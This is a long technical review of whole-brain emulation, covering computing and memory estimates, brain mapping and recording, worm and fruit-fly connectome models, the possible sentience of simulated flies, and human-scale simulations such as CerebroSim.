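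The chemistry row probably overstates the computing needed. Its figure is based on updating every substance 10,000 times a second, but many chemical changes take seconds or hours. Updating all the substances once a second would bring the total down to 10²¹. The real figure is likely in between, since some reactions inside neurons take less than a millisecond.

El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can do 1.74 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. In theory, that is enough for the first and fourth rows. It would be nearly 300 times too slow for the fifth and wouldn't have enough memory.

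Published estimates for simple models are similar. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives about 10¹⁹ calculations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes for a human brain. For a mouse, it gives 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, whereas the original report gives about 10¹⁴. Updating synapses at every step instead of at every spike could easily account for this difference. An estimate of the computing needed for a brain therefore means little unless it specifies both the method and the level of detail.

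### Mistakes in the roadmap's arithmetic

Several of Sandberg and Bostrom's figures don't follow from their inputs. At level 4, they assume 10¹⁵ synapses, ten calculations per synapse and 1,000 steps a second, which makes 10¹⁹ calculations a second, ten times the number in their table. At level 5, they take the number of calculations needed to simulate a compartment for one millisecond and multiply it by 10,000 steps a second. A second contains only 1,000 milliseconds, so their result of 10²² should be 10²¹.

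The roadmap's largest mistake is in an appendix, which gives 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits as the memory for a brain with 10¹⁵ compartments. Each compartment has 14 one-byte values, so the correct figure is 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the wrong figure as the top of the roadmap's storage range.

The table of computing needs also gives dates by which $1 million would buy enough computing power. However, the optimistic dates are based on Roadrunner, a supercomputer that reached 10¹⁵ calculations a second in 2008 and cost about $100 million. If they are treated as forecasts for machines of that price, the date for 10¹⁸ calculations a second is 2019. El Capitan passed that speed about five years later, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that such machines typically cost $600 million. Hardware has therefore improved more slowly than the optimistic forecast, but a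 delay of a few years matters much less than not knowing whether an emulation needs level 4 or level 9.

### Copying a brain or matching its abilities

Some much lower estimates are of the computing needed to match the brain's performance rather than to simulate the brain itself. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many instructions a second a computer needs to do the same image processing as the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. He then scaled that up to the whole brain and got 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In his 2020 report, Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ calculations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software.

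These numbers are lower because a program can do a neuron's job without copying the neuron, just as a calculator can add without simulating a person's brain. Moravec's method works best where people already know what the tissue does, as with the retina, and is much less certain for memory or planning, where he had no equivalent program to compare.

Sandberg and Bostrom point out that emulation, by contrast, wouldn't require a programmer to understand how a brain plans or remembers, only what its parts are and how each one responds. The extra computing in effect makes up for not understanding the whole.

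The difference between the two kinds of estimate matters when asking whether a computer could have a mind. Kanai and Ma, for example, think a conscious copy needs internal parts that correspond to the brain's. A computer that met Carlsmith's target might do everything a person can without such parts, so arguments about replacing neurons one by one would not apply to it.

### Waiting for memory

Schons estimates that the simplest model of a mouse brain would need about 20 graphics processors (GPUs), and that of a human brain about 20,000. Each GPU would handle 3.5 million neurons for the mouse and 4.3 million for the human. Both figures are close to what memory alone would allow. The human model's 3 petabytes, spread over 20,000 GPUs, is 150 gigabytes each, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the most memory on a single GPU at 288 gigabytes.

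The computer has to read the model quickly as well as store it. In the third row of the estimate above, it reads all 3 petabytes 10,000 times a second and does only about one calculation per byte. Processors can calculate much faster than they can fetch data, so they would spend most of their time waiting. Engineers call this problem the memory wall, and the gap between the two speeds has widened. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak calculating speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, those rates compound to about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold.

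Links between chips affect simulation speed because a neuron with 5,000 synapses may have targets on many GPUs, and each of those GPUs must receive every spike the neuron fires. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* attributes the slowness of a human-scale run on 14,000 GPUs to these links. The run took two minutes to simulate each second of brain activity. Programs that send messages only when neurons fire reduce the traffic, but they reduce it less in dense, highly active networks.

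Yet hardware can't be the main obstacle for small animals. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as a roundworm has, but there is still no convincing digital worm. The short summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier.

### Recording and mapping real brains

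To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its connections and recordings of its neurons' activity. Schons's guide gives the largest share of neurons anyone has recorded in each species, and a rough cost for tracing one neuron and its connections. Zanichelli and colleagues give the cost of the first worm map.

| Animal | Neurons recorded | Cost to map one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 50% | $16,500 for the 1986 map |
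| Larval zebrafish | About 80% | About $100 |
| Fruit fly | About 1% | About $100 |
| Mouse | About 2% | Over $1,000 |
| Human | About 0% | No estimate |

The zebrafish figure is less impressive than it looks. The usual method makes active neurons glow and films them at one to 30 frames a second. A spike lasts only a few thousandths of a second, so most of these recordings show roughly how active a neuron was but miss its individual spikes. They also last minutes or hours, usually with the animal's head held still. In a freely crawling worm, coverage falls below a third because software loses track of the neurons as the body bends.

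Recording every neuron in a larger brain is much further off. In the 1980s researchers could record about five neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. They can now film a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Recording a whole brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. Microscopes can't image deep into living tissue and electrodes damage it, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult.

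Mapping is easier to scale up because the tissue is dead. Researchers preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from one image to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes, which takes most of the labour. At $1,000 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $70 billion. Schons thinks new methods could reduce this to $100 million and map the brain in about five years. These methods include swelling the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it, labelling each neuron with its own combination of proteins, and using AI to correct the tracing. His estimate is $1.40 per neuron, at least 700 times less than today's cost, so it depends on all of these methods working well together on a whole brain.

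Images of a whole human brain would need about 10²¹ bytes, at one byte for each ten-nanometre cube. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that all the digital storage in the world is only 16 times that. The finished list of connections would be far smaller, about 3 petabytes by the estimate above, so a project could delete most images after tracing them.

Even a perfect map would leave many numbers in the equations unknown. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but reveal little about which receptors and ion channels it has. Researchers can work out some of this from shape, since larger synapses in the mouse cortex are reliably stronger. A scan would also miss any information the brain held only in its ongoing activity. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulated person to forget the time just before the scan but keep older memories. They point to people who recovered after their brain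 activity temporarily stopped when they nearly drowned in icy water.

### What counts as a minimal emulation

In the web edition, Zanichelli and colleagues set out what a model needs before they will call it an emulation:

- It includes approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- Its connections follow an accurate map of the synapses.
- It has different types of cell.
- Its neurons are at least as detailed as point neurons.
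- It runs on the timescale of spikes.

They also raise their threshold for a "whole brain" from 90 to 95 per cent of neurons, and add that the model must cover 95 per cent of the brain's volume.

This list doesn't require plasticity, so a minimal emulation might never learn anything. Sandberg and Bostrom think that a human emulation whose synapses couldn't change would probably be a severely confused mind, unable to form lasting memories. Schons, who helped write the list, argues in his own essay that any viable emulation must also include plasticity, some non-neuronal cells and chemical systems such as hormones. His guide adds multi-compartment neurons and a virtual body. The two standards are compatible if the list is for deciding what to call an emulation and Schons's requirements are for deciding whether it is any good. But a headline about the first "emulation" of an animal could be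 based on either standard.

### Which details matter?

Plasticity is the feature researchers most agree on, but they don't know how much of its chemistry a model has to include. Biologists have linked about 200 substances to changes in synapses. Many may be backups for each other, and Sandberg and Bostrom guess that a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of what experiments have found. By the estimate above, each extra one-byte variable adds 0.4 petabytes for a human brain. Five would add 2 petabytes, which would fit in El Capitan's memory, but 200 would add 80 petabytes, about 15 times what it can hold.

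The main obstacle to emulating neuromodulators is a lack of knowledge rather than computing power. Biologists know of more than 200, and Sandberg and Bostrom think modelling them all is probably crucial, because they affect mood, learning and consciousness. A wiring diagram can't show where they act, because dopamine, for example, can drift from one synapse through the surrounding fluid to others up to 20 micrometres away. Few sensors can measure such molecules in a living brain.

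Simulating glia may take fewer computing resources than the roadmap suggests. Glia can excite and inhibit nearby neurons, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought that modelling them in the same way as neurons would increase storage at least tenfold. But a human brain has about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, so the number of cells alone wouldn't justify that estimate. Glial signals also take seconds, so a program could update them much less often than neurons. However, according to a reply to a reader's comment at Asimov Press, which published Schons's essay, almost no brain models include glia, and data on them are even scarcer than data on neurons.

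Gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically, are about two nanometres wide, while mapping projects usually aim for images with a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. A map can therefore be excellent for chemical synapses and still miss gap junctions. Gap junctions also make simulation slower, because the neurons they link influence each other continuously and not only when they spike.

The best argument for leaving out biological detail is that simple models sometimes work. A fruit fly model without gap junctions, glia or realistic neuromodulation has made mostly correct predictions about feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that the circuits for those behaviors can work without the missing details, but much weaker evidence about hunger, sleep or learning, where slow chemical changes are likely to matter more.

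### An experiment that could settle it

Nobody knows yet what level of detail is needed, because no one has enough data on a single animal to compare levels. When a model makes a bad prediction, the cause could be a missing feature, an error in the brain map or a wrong guess about a synapse's strength. Good predictions can also be misleading, because very different model settings can produce the same recorded activity.

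A larval zebrafish, with about 100,000 neurons, would be a good subject for a decisive test. Researchers would record as many of its neurons as possible while using light to switch particular cells on and off to see what those cells affect. They would then map the wiring and key molecules of the same fish and build the most detailed model they could. Next they would remove one feature at a time, such as glia or gap junctions, readjusting the rest of the model each time to compensate. They would test how well each version predicted the fish's responses to stimulation they hadn't used to build the model.

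Sandberg and Bostrom sensibly suggest ignoring errors smaller than the natural variation in a real brain, which never responds in exactly the same way twice. A feature would matter if removing it pushed the errors above that level. The researchers could also test their methods on an invented brain whose wiring and settings they already knew. The summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts the cost of an emulation project for an animal with under a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

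Part of this test already exists. ZAPBench, a public benchmark, gives a model ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons and scores its prediction of the next 30 seconds. But the recordings capture only about one frame a second, so a model could get the timing of every spike wrong and still score well. Thirty seconds is also too short to show whether a model can form lasting memories. To find out whether gene activity matters, researchers would need to train the fish, then test both the fish and the model days later.

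The level of detail needed therefore probably depends on what the emulation is for. Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulation meant to run for only a few days could leave out the growth of new neurons, for instance, but one meant to run for years might have to include it. The level of detail may also depend on the species. If a fish model works without glia, that would be a reason to try leaving them out of a mouse model, but researchers would still have to test the mouse model separately. They can't record enough of a human brain to run such a test, so for a human model they would have to rely on whatever pattern they had found in smaller animals.

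## Worm and fly: running a complete wiring diagram

Neuroscientists still have no generally accepted emulation of the roundworm *C. elegans*, though it ought to be the easiest animal to emulate. It has 302 neurons, a laptop can run a model of all of them, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. The fruit fly's map is much newer and covers over 400 times as many neurons, but a model based on it has already predicted previously unknown facts about real flies.

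### What the worm's map leaves out

The 1986 map lists about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections between neurons and muscles. Its makers spent 15 years on it, tracing neurons in coloured pen across printed microscope images. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the images came from five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. Later maps of individual worms showed that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, so the composite may not match the nervous system of any single worm.

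The map also doesn't show whether each connection excites or inhibits the next cell, or how strongly. Even if we didn't know whether just 100 of the connections were excitatory or inhibitory, there would be about 10³⁰ possible networks. Measuring these properties directly is slow because a researcher has to cut through the worm's tough outer layer, hold the animal still and record from one or a few cells at a time.

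Many signals also bypass the synapses. The worm's genes encode over 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can drift from one neuron to others it doesn't touch, and biologists have matched them to receptors in 461 combinations. Some act within seconds, so a modeller can't treat them all as slow background influences. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the routes predicted from the wiring. No simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides yet.

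Good recordings of activity could make up for some of these gaps, because modellers could adjust the unknown values until the model behaved like the worm. But one of the largest sets of recordings from freely moving worms covers only about 150 neurons in each of 60 animals, for 16 minutes at fewer than two frames a second. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an attempt to predict activity without any biological detail, by training artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best networks predicted activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Extending that to two minutes would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

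### OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

OpenWorm, a collaborative project that began in 2011, combined the wiring diagram with models of ion channels, muscles and a body moving through fluid. Its developers had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and used values from other species for the rest. The simulated worm can crawl, but signals pass only from its neurons to its body, so it can't respond to what it touches or smells.

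BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers released in 2024, closes that loop. Its virtual worm has 96 muscles and zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as real worms do. Its neurons are far more detailed than point neurons, with sections under two micrometres long and 14 types of ion channel. But the model includes only 136 neurons, fewer than half the worm's total.

The team used an optimisation program to set the strengths of BAAIWorm's connections, rather than measuring them in worms. The strengths were adjusted so that the model's neurons would rise and fall together in the same pattern as recorded ones. The mean squared error in these correlations was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a reasonable fit, but it isn't an independent test, because the strengths were adjusted to produce it. When the team deleted synapses or gap junctions, the simulated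 worm moved forward less well, which shows that the model relies on its connections but not that their strengths match a real worm's.

Real worms also learn to approach smells they associate with food, and neither model does. One group has proposed systematically disturbing the neurons to work out how every one responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. That seems a better use of effort than adding more detail to neurons whose connections are partly guesswork.

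### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Fly researchers have two advantages. Software can estimate from microscope images which transmitter each neuron releases, which gives a reasonable guess at whether the neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. Geneticists have also bred flies in which light switches a chosen type of neuron on or off, so researchers can test a model's predictions about that type in a living animal.

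Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the fly's connectome into a network of 127,400 point neurons. Whenever a neuron fires, it changes the input to each of its targets by

*w* = ± *n* × 0.275 millivolts

where *n* is the number of synapses between the two cells, and the sign depends on the transmitter. The team took every other value from earlier work, so 0.275 was the only number they could adjust. A resting neuron has to rise by 7 millivolts to fire. Since each input fades within milliseconds, about 160 excitatory synapses have to be active at once to make a resting cell fire.

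The team first activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and looked for a response in MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. MN9 fired every time. When the team randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulated brains.

The researchers then compared the model with living flies. They used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched for the proboscis to extend.

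| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right for 95 per cent of the types, but always predicting "no extension" would have been right for 87 per cent. It is more impressive that ten of the model's eleven positive predictions were correct. Across all their experiments, Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions and found that 91 per cent held, or 84 per cent without this screen. The lower figure better reflects how well the model predicts anything difficult.

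The model's most convincing success concerned a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had thought triggered attraction in flies. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Both predictions were correct.

Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. The model leaves these out, along with gap junctions, the shapes of neurons and internal states such as hunger.

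### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, cleaning its antennae and eating. The company claimed it had connected a complete brain emulation to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

Eon Systems' later account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain is Shiu's model, which exchanges signals with the virtual body every 15 milliseconds. A fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the rest of the body, but the software reads only a few, and the team set by hand how strongly each one affects speed or turning. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these signals into leg movements, so the connectome might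 determine when the fly walks but not how its legs move. The team also describes the fly's vision as somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on behaviour. Shiu accepts in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

Realistic walking is poor evidence for a brain model when the movement comes from training. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. They connected the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into commands for the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's connectome,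 because all the learning took place in the artificial network. The virtual fly in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* walks and flies without a connectome, using a network trained on real flies' movements.

A connectome can still help a network learn. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's wiring as the layout of an artificial network and trained it to control a virtual fly. In the sharpest turns, the virtual fly was off course by an average of 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 for a network with rewired connections and 13.9 for a conventional one. But the researchers treated glutamate as excitatory, although it often inhibits neurons in flies, and a version that ignored connection strengths still beat the comparison networks. Training can evidently compensate for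 a good deal of biological error. The experiment supports the claim that the fly's layout is useful for controlling a fly's body, but not that the network works like a fly's brain.

### What the wiring does without training

In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) used two newer maps, one from a female fly and one from a male, that include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A simulation could therefore follow signals from the senses to the motor neurons without a trained network in between. Muñoz Arias also labelled every engineered part, so readers can tell where each behaviour came from.

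| Behaviour | What produced it |
|---|---|
| Extending the proboscis when sugar touches its tip | The wiring |
| Stiffening a leg joint against a push | The wiring |
| Signalling take-off when a shape looms | The wiring and a simple detector that reads the escape neurons; male map only |
| A stepping rhythm within single legs | The wiring, but only in a model that used firing rates instead of spikes |
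| Walking on six legs | An engineered controller, with speed and direction set by the wiring |
| Staying upright in flight | A trained controller, with turning set by the wiring |

The leg reflex survived in 39 of 40 tests in which Muñoz Arias changed the type or settings of the simulated muscles or replaced them with motors. But the wiring never held the body up, and the fly tipped over when all six legs were on the ground. The missing coordination may depend on gap junctions, neuromodulators or the true strengths of synapses. The simulated body could also cause some of the trouble. In flight, it stops spinning much sooner than a real fly's body does.

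A month earlier, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) had reported a more striking result. A simulated body controlled by the untrained network reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. With a rewired network it reached 18 per cent, and it reached only 2 per cent when the team replayed the intact network's leg commands with the senses off. The team also tested 15 pathways that control known behaviours in real flies, but only seven worked as expected. In one failure, the neuron that triggers an escape jump couldn't activate the jump muscle's motor neuron until the team added a substitute for the gap junction that links them in a real fly.

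Muñoz Arias rebuilt this experiment and traced the navigation to a rule in the software between the network and the body. The rule compares the odour on either side of the fly and slows the legs on the side where the odour is stronger, which turns the fly towards the source. The network contributes a single number, the valence, which is positive if the odour is attractive and determines how strongly the rule acts.

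| Network | Its own valence | Sources reached | Sources reached with valence fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.50 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled | 0.15 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Odour-learning centre disabled | 0 | 2.7 | 24.8 |

With the valence fixed, a fly with a scrambled brain found food as well as an intact one. With the rule switched off, the intact fly reached 1.9 sources, the same as a fly wandering at random. The rebuilt fly reached fewer sources than the original, and Muñoz Arias had to fill gaps in the published description, so the two systems aren't identical. Even so, these tests change what the original result means. The female fly's wiring helped signal that the odour was attractive, because shuffling it destroyed that signal, but it didn't determine which way the fly went.

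Minnick and colleagues also trained their simulated fly to avoid an odour by weakening the synapses that contribute to the valence. This is closer to how real flies learn, but the same rule would still have turned the new valence into movement. At first, any odour activated 68 per cent of the cells that should distinguish between smells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. The learning became specific to the odour only after the team cut one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength.

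### Why a fly can do more than a larger culture

A full CL1 culture has about 800,000 neurons, nearly six times as many as a fly's brain. The fly finds its way around, learns, fights and, as Schons notes, courts its mates with songs specific to its species. The best reported result for a CL1 culture is modest improvement on simple games.

The shuffling experiments are the best evidence that wiring accounts for much of this difference. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the fly model's connections without changing the number of neurons, the model almost always stopped responding to sugar. Muñoz Arias found that the response survived when neurons swapped partners of the same cell type, but disappeared when they swapped partners more widely. Evolution determined which cell types connect to which, so the model responded to sugar without training. A culture has no such inherited wiring pattern,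 so researchers had to search for stimulation settings that produced useful behaviour.

The fly also receives far more information. The female map contains 16,151 sensory neurons and 805 motor neurons, whereas a CL1 has about 60 usable electrodes for both input and output. In the fly, motor neurons are most strongly influenced by sensory neurons in the same part of the body, which is how a leg can resist a push without involving the brain. But connecting a network to a body doesn't create such circuits. The worm connectome in the digital sphinx had a fly's legs and sensors, but its activity still had nothing to do with how a fly's nervous system works.

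A real fly's need for food and water changes its behaviour. Hunger alters how its sugar-sensing neurons respond, and thirst does the same for its water-sensing neurons, so the fly may approach a drop of liquid at one moment and ignore the same drop later. Nothing comparable happens in a CL1 or in the fly models. The models include a feeding circuit but do not simulate hunger or thirst, so they are incomplete as models of an agent even where the wiring is accurate.

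Neuron count can still rule some things out. A fly has more motor neurons controlling its legs than a worm has neurons in its whole body, so a worm's nervous system couldn't control those legs without help from a trained network. A large number of neurons allows for complex abilities, but it isn't evidence that a system has them.

### Could a fly, or a copy of one, feel anything?

The fly's abilities make it a much better candidate for agency than any neuron culture. It is harder to say whether the fly is sentient. Flies learn to avoid smells paired with electric shocks, and flies that have lost a leg can remain oversensitive to heat long after the wound has healed. The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein have argued that the insect brain combines information about the body and its surroundings much as the mammalian midbrain does. If Björn Merker is right that this is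 the basis of consciousness, an insect doesn't need a cortex to have experiences.

On the other hand, insects often keep putting weight on a crushed leg, and biologists have watched a locust go on feeding while a mantis ate it. In connectome models, a network of very simple neurons can extend a proboscis towards sugar or signal an escape from a looming shape, so a fly's quick reactions are weak evidence that it feels anything. Lasting changes after an injury are better evidence because they suggest more than a reflex, but they could also happen without experience. Sentience in flies seems a realistic possibility, but nobody has established it.

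If flies are sentient and functionalism is true, a sufficiently faithful emulation of a fly would be sentient too. Biological naturalists and supporters of integrated information theory would deny that a program on an ordinary computer could be sentient. Today's models are weak candidates for sentience even by functionalist standards. Shiu's model doesn't include hunger or learning, and none of its neurons fire without stimulation.

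The risk would grow as the models improved, since a faithful emulation would need the internal states and the capacity to learn from harm that make suffering plausible. An emulation would also be easy to copy. A modern laptop can run an insect-sized network, so one laboratory could run thousands of simulated flies at once and repeat a painful experiment on each. Researchers could reduce that risk with little effort by testing memory with simulated sugar instead of simulated shocks, and by leaving out the circuits that respond to injury unless the experiment is about them.

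## Mouse cortex and human-scale simulations: what supercomputers can and cannot run

The fruit fly models start from a complete map of one animal's wiring. Nobody has such a map for any mammal, so researchers who simulate mouse or human brains have to fill in most of the connections from averages. Even so, the largest brain model so far, from September 2026, has as many neurons as a human brain.

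### What Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project delivered

The Blue Brain Project began in Switzerland in 2005. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project used an IBM supercomputer to simulate a cortical column, a narrow cylinder of a rat's cortex, down to the ion channels. The team based the model mainly on data from 15,000 experiments. Henry Markram, who founded the project, said in 2009 that a working model of a human brain was possible within ten years. The project's best-known result, published in 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons from a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex.

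The Human Brain Project, a European programme that grew out of Blue Brain, started in 2013 with original plans that included simulating a whole human brain. Its whole-brain simulations mainly used The Virtual Brain, software that calculates the average activity of large groups of neurons instead of individual spikes. The project ended in 2023 without producing a simulated human brain, but other groups still use its brain atlases, shared data and simulation software.

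Blue Brain modelled neurons in detail but only in a tiny piece of tissue, while The Virtual Brain covers the whole brain but does not model individual neurons. Recent supercomputers have reduced this trade-off between detail and size but have not removed it.

### Three recent runs

In the table, a node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer. Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai developed the Digital Brain, which their first paper called the Digital Twin Brain. The mouse model is a joint project of Japanese researchers and the Allen Institute in Seattle. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest run, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen.

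| | Digital Brain | Mouse cortex | CerebroSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Neurons | 86 billion | 9 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 47.8 trillion | 26 billion | 100 trillion |
| Synapses per neuron | About 560 | About 2,900 | About 1,200 |
| Neuron model | Point neurons | Hundreds of compartments each | Point neurons |
| Source of wiring | One person's brain scans | Databases of mouse cells and pathways | Brain scans |
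| Plasticity | None | None | None |
| Machine | 14,012 GPUs | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | LineShine, 18,432 nodes |
| Seconds of computing per second of brain time | 65 to 119 | Up to 32 | Not reported |

Simple models have therefore reached the human number of neurons. Whether they have reached the human number of synapses depends on the estimate. CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses match the number Feng and colleagues use for the brain, but are a quarter of the 400 trillion Schons's figures imply. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, put the total at about a quadrillion, ten times CerebroSim's number.

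Simulations with large neuron counts also predate these models. In 2012 IBM's Compass software ran 65 billion neurons with 16 trillion synapses, 388 times slower than real time, and later that year IBM reported simulating over 500 billion neurons with 100 trillion synapses. But IBM was testing the design of a computer chip, and its "neurons" were simplified units for that chip. In 2019 a Japanese team simulated 68 billion neurons of a human-sized cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, so a model can come close to the human neuron count without including any cortex. Most neurons in the cerebellum have few synapses.

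The recent models are much closer to the anatomy of a real brain than IBM's runs were. They still lack measured wiring, much of the biology of individual neurons, plasticity and a body. They are also slower than a brain, and nobody has thoroughly tested whether they behave like one.

### A mouse cortex with branching neurons

The mouse model has far fewer neurons than the human models but represents each in much more detail. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a model of 86 regions that the team built by combining its databases of cell types and of the pathways between brain regions. The model represents each neuron as a branching tree of compartments.

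The model still simplifies the dendrites. The team's simulator, Neulite, specialises in what the Allen Institute calls perisomatic models, in which the channels that produce spikes are found only around the cell body. The dendrites conduct current passively, so they can't produce local spikes as real dendrites do. A model neuron can therefore have hundreds of compartments without reproducing everything that a mouse neuron's dendrites do.

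Fugaku needed at most 32 seconds to simulate a second of activity, which is fast for a model like this. A detailed model of the rat's somatosensory cortex, the area that processes touch, takes about six days to produce ten minutes of activity on clusters with 120 processors, or about 860 seconds of computing per simulated second (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*). But Fugaku achieved its speed by giving each node only about 62 neurons.

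Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who also co-wrote *State of Brain Emulation*, told GeekWire that a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. But if computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of macaque brain activity would take about six hours, and one second of human brain activity would take three and a half days, if the human model fitted at all. These may be overestimates, since some of the present 32 seconds is probably spent on communication, which wouldn't grow as quickly.

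Arkhipov also warned that being able to run a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". The mouse model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. It covers only the cortex, which has about a seventh of the mouse's neurons.

### How CerebroSim delivers a spike

CerebroSim divides its neurons among 294,912 processes, or copies of the program running in parallel, each of which simulates about 290,000 neurons. When a neuron fires, the program has to send the spike to every process that holds one of that neuron's targets. On average, a process sends spikes to about 19,000 others.

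The average message is 357 bytes, but the links between LineShine's nodes work efficiently only with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sending every message separately would waste over 90 per cent of a link's capacity. One common alternative is to send all the spikes to every process and have each process discard the ones it doesn't need, but at this scale sorting through them takes too long.

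Feng and colleagues route spikes through intermediate processes. The software treats the processes as if they sat in a three-dimensional grid, where each can send directly to any other in the same row, column or stack. A message can reach any process within three hops, much as a letter can go to the right floor, then corridor, then room. At each stop, the software delivers the spikes that belong there and bundles the rest by their next stop. If the grid is roughly a cube, each process exchanges packets with about 200 others instead of 19,000.

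The software also takes advantage of the time signals take to travel along axons. The average delay in the model is 76 time steps, so most spikes don't have to arrive immediately. CerebroSim first sends the spikes that are due soon, then uses any spare capacity to send later ones ahead of time. A spike that arrives early affects its target only at the correct step. In tests, the new routing made the whole program 59 to 262 per cent faster than broadcasting every spike.

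Once the spikes arrive, several processor cores update the neurons at the same time. If two cores changed the same neuron at once, one change could overwrite the other. CerebroSim prevents this by assigning each neuron to only one core, so no core has to wait for another before updating a neuron.

### Calculating synapses instead of storing them

A list of 100 trillion synapses takes up a great deal of memory, because the program needs to know each one's target, strength and delay. CerebroSim avoids storing the list by using a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, or seed, into a long series of numbers. The series looks random, but the same seed always produces the same series. For each neuron *i*, the program in effect calculates

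synapses of neuron *i* = *G*(seed*ᵢ*, connection rules)

where *G* is the generator and the rules give the probability of connecting to each group of neurons. When a neuron fires, CerebroSim works out its seed, generates the synapses, delivers the spike and discards the list. The next time that neuron fires, the same calculation gives the same targets, strengths and delays.

In a test covering 0.78 per cent of the brain's regions, a more compact index cut the memory needed to 65 per cent of the original, and generating the synapses cut it to 22 per cent. The extra calculations hardly slowed the program, because the processors had plenty of spare capacity. The full run averaged 24 quadrillion calculations a second, about 1 per cent of what its nodes could do in theory. The rest of the time went mostly on fetching data and on work other than arithmetic.

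The Digital Brain doesn't store individual synapses either, according to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025). This makes sense for both models, because nobody has measured the individual synapses of a human brain, so storing trillions of invented ones would add no information about it.

### One person's scans without that person's memories

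The wiring of the Digital Brain comes from scans of Jianfeng Feng, one of its authors. One type of scan shows how much grey matter is in each small block of the brain, or voxel, which determines how many neurons the model puts there. Another type, diffusion imaging, tracks water moving along bundles of axons and roughly indicates how strongly two voxels are connected. CerebroSim uses the same two kinds of information.

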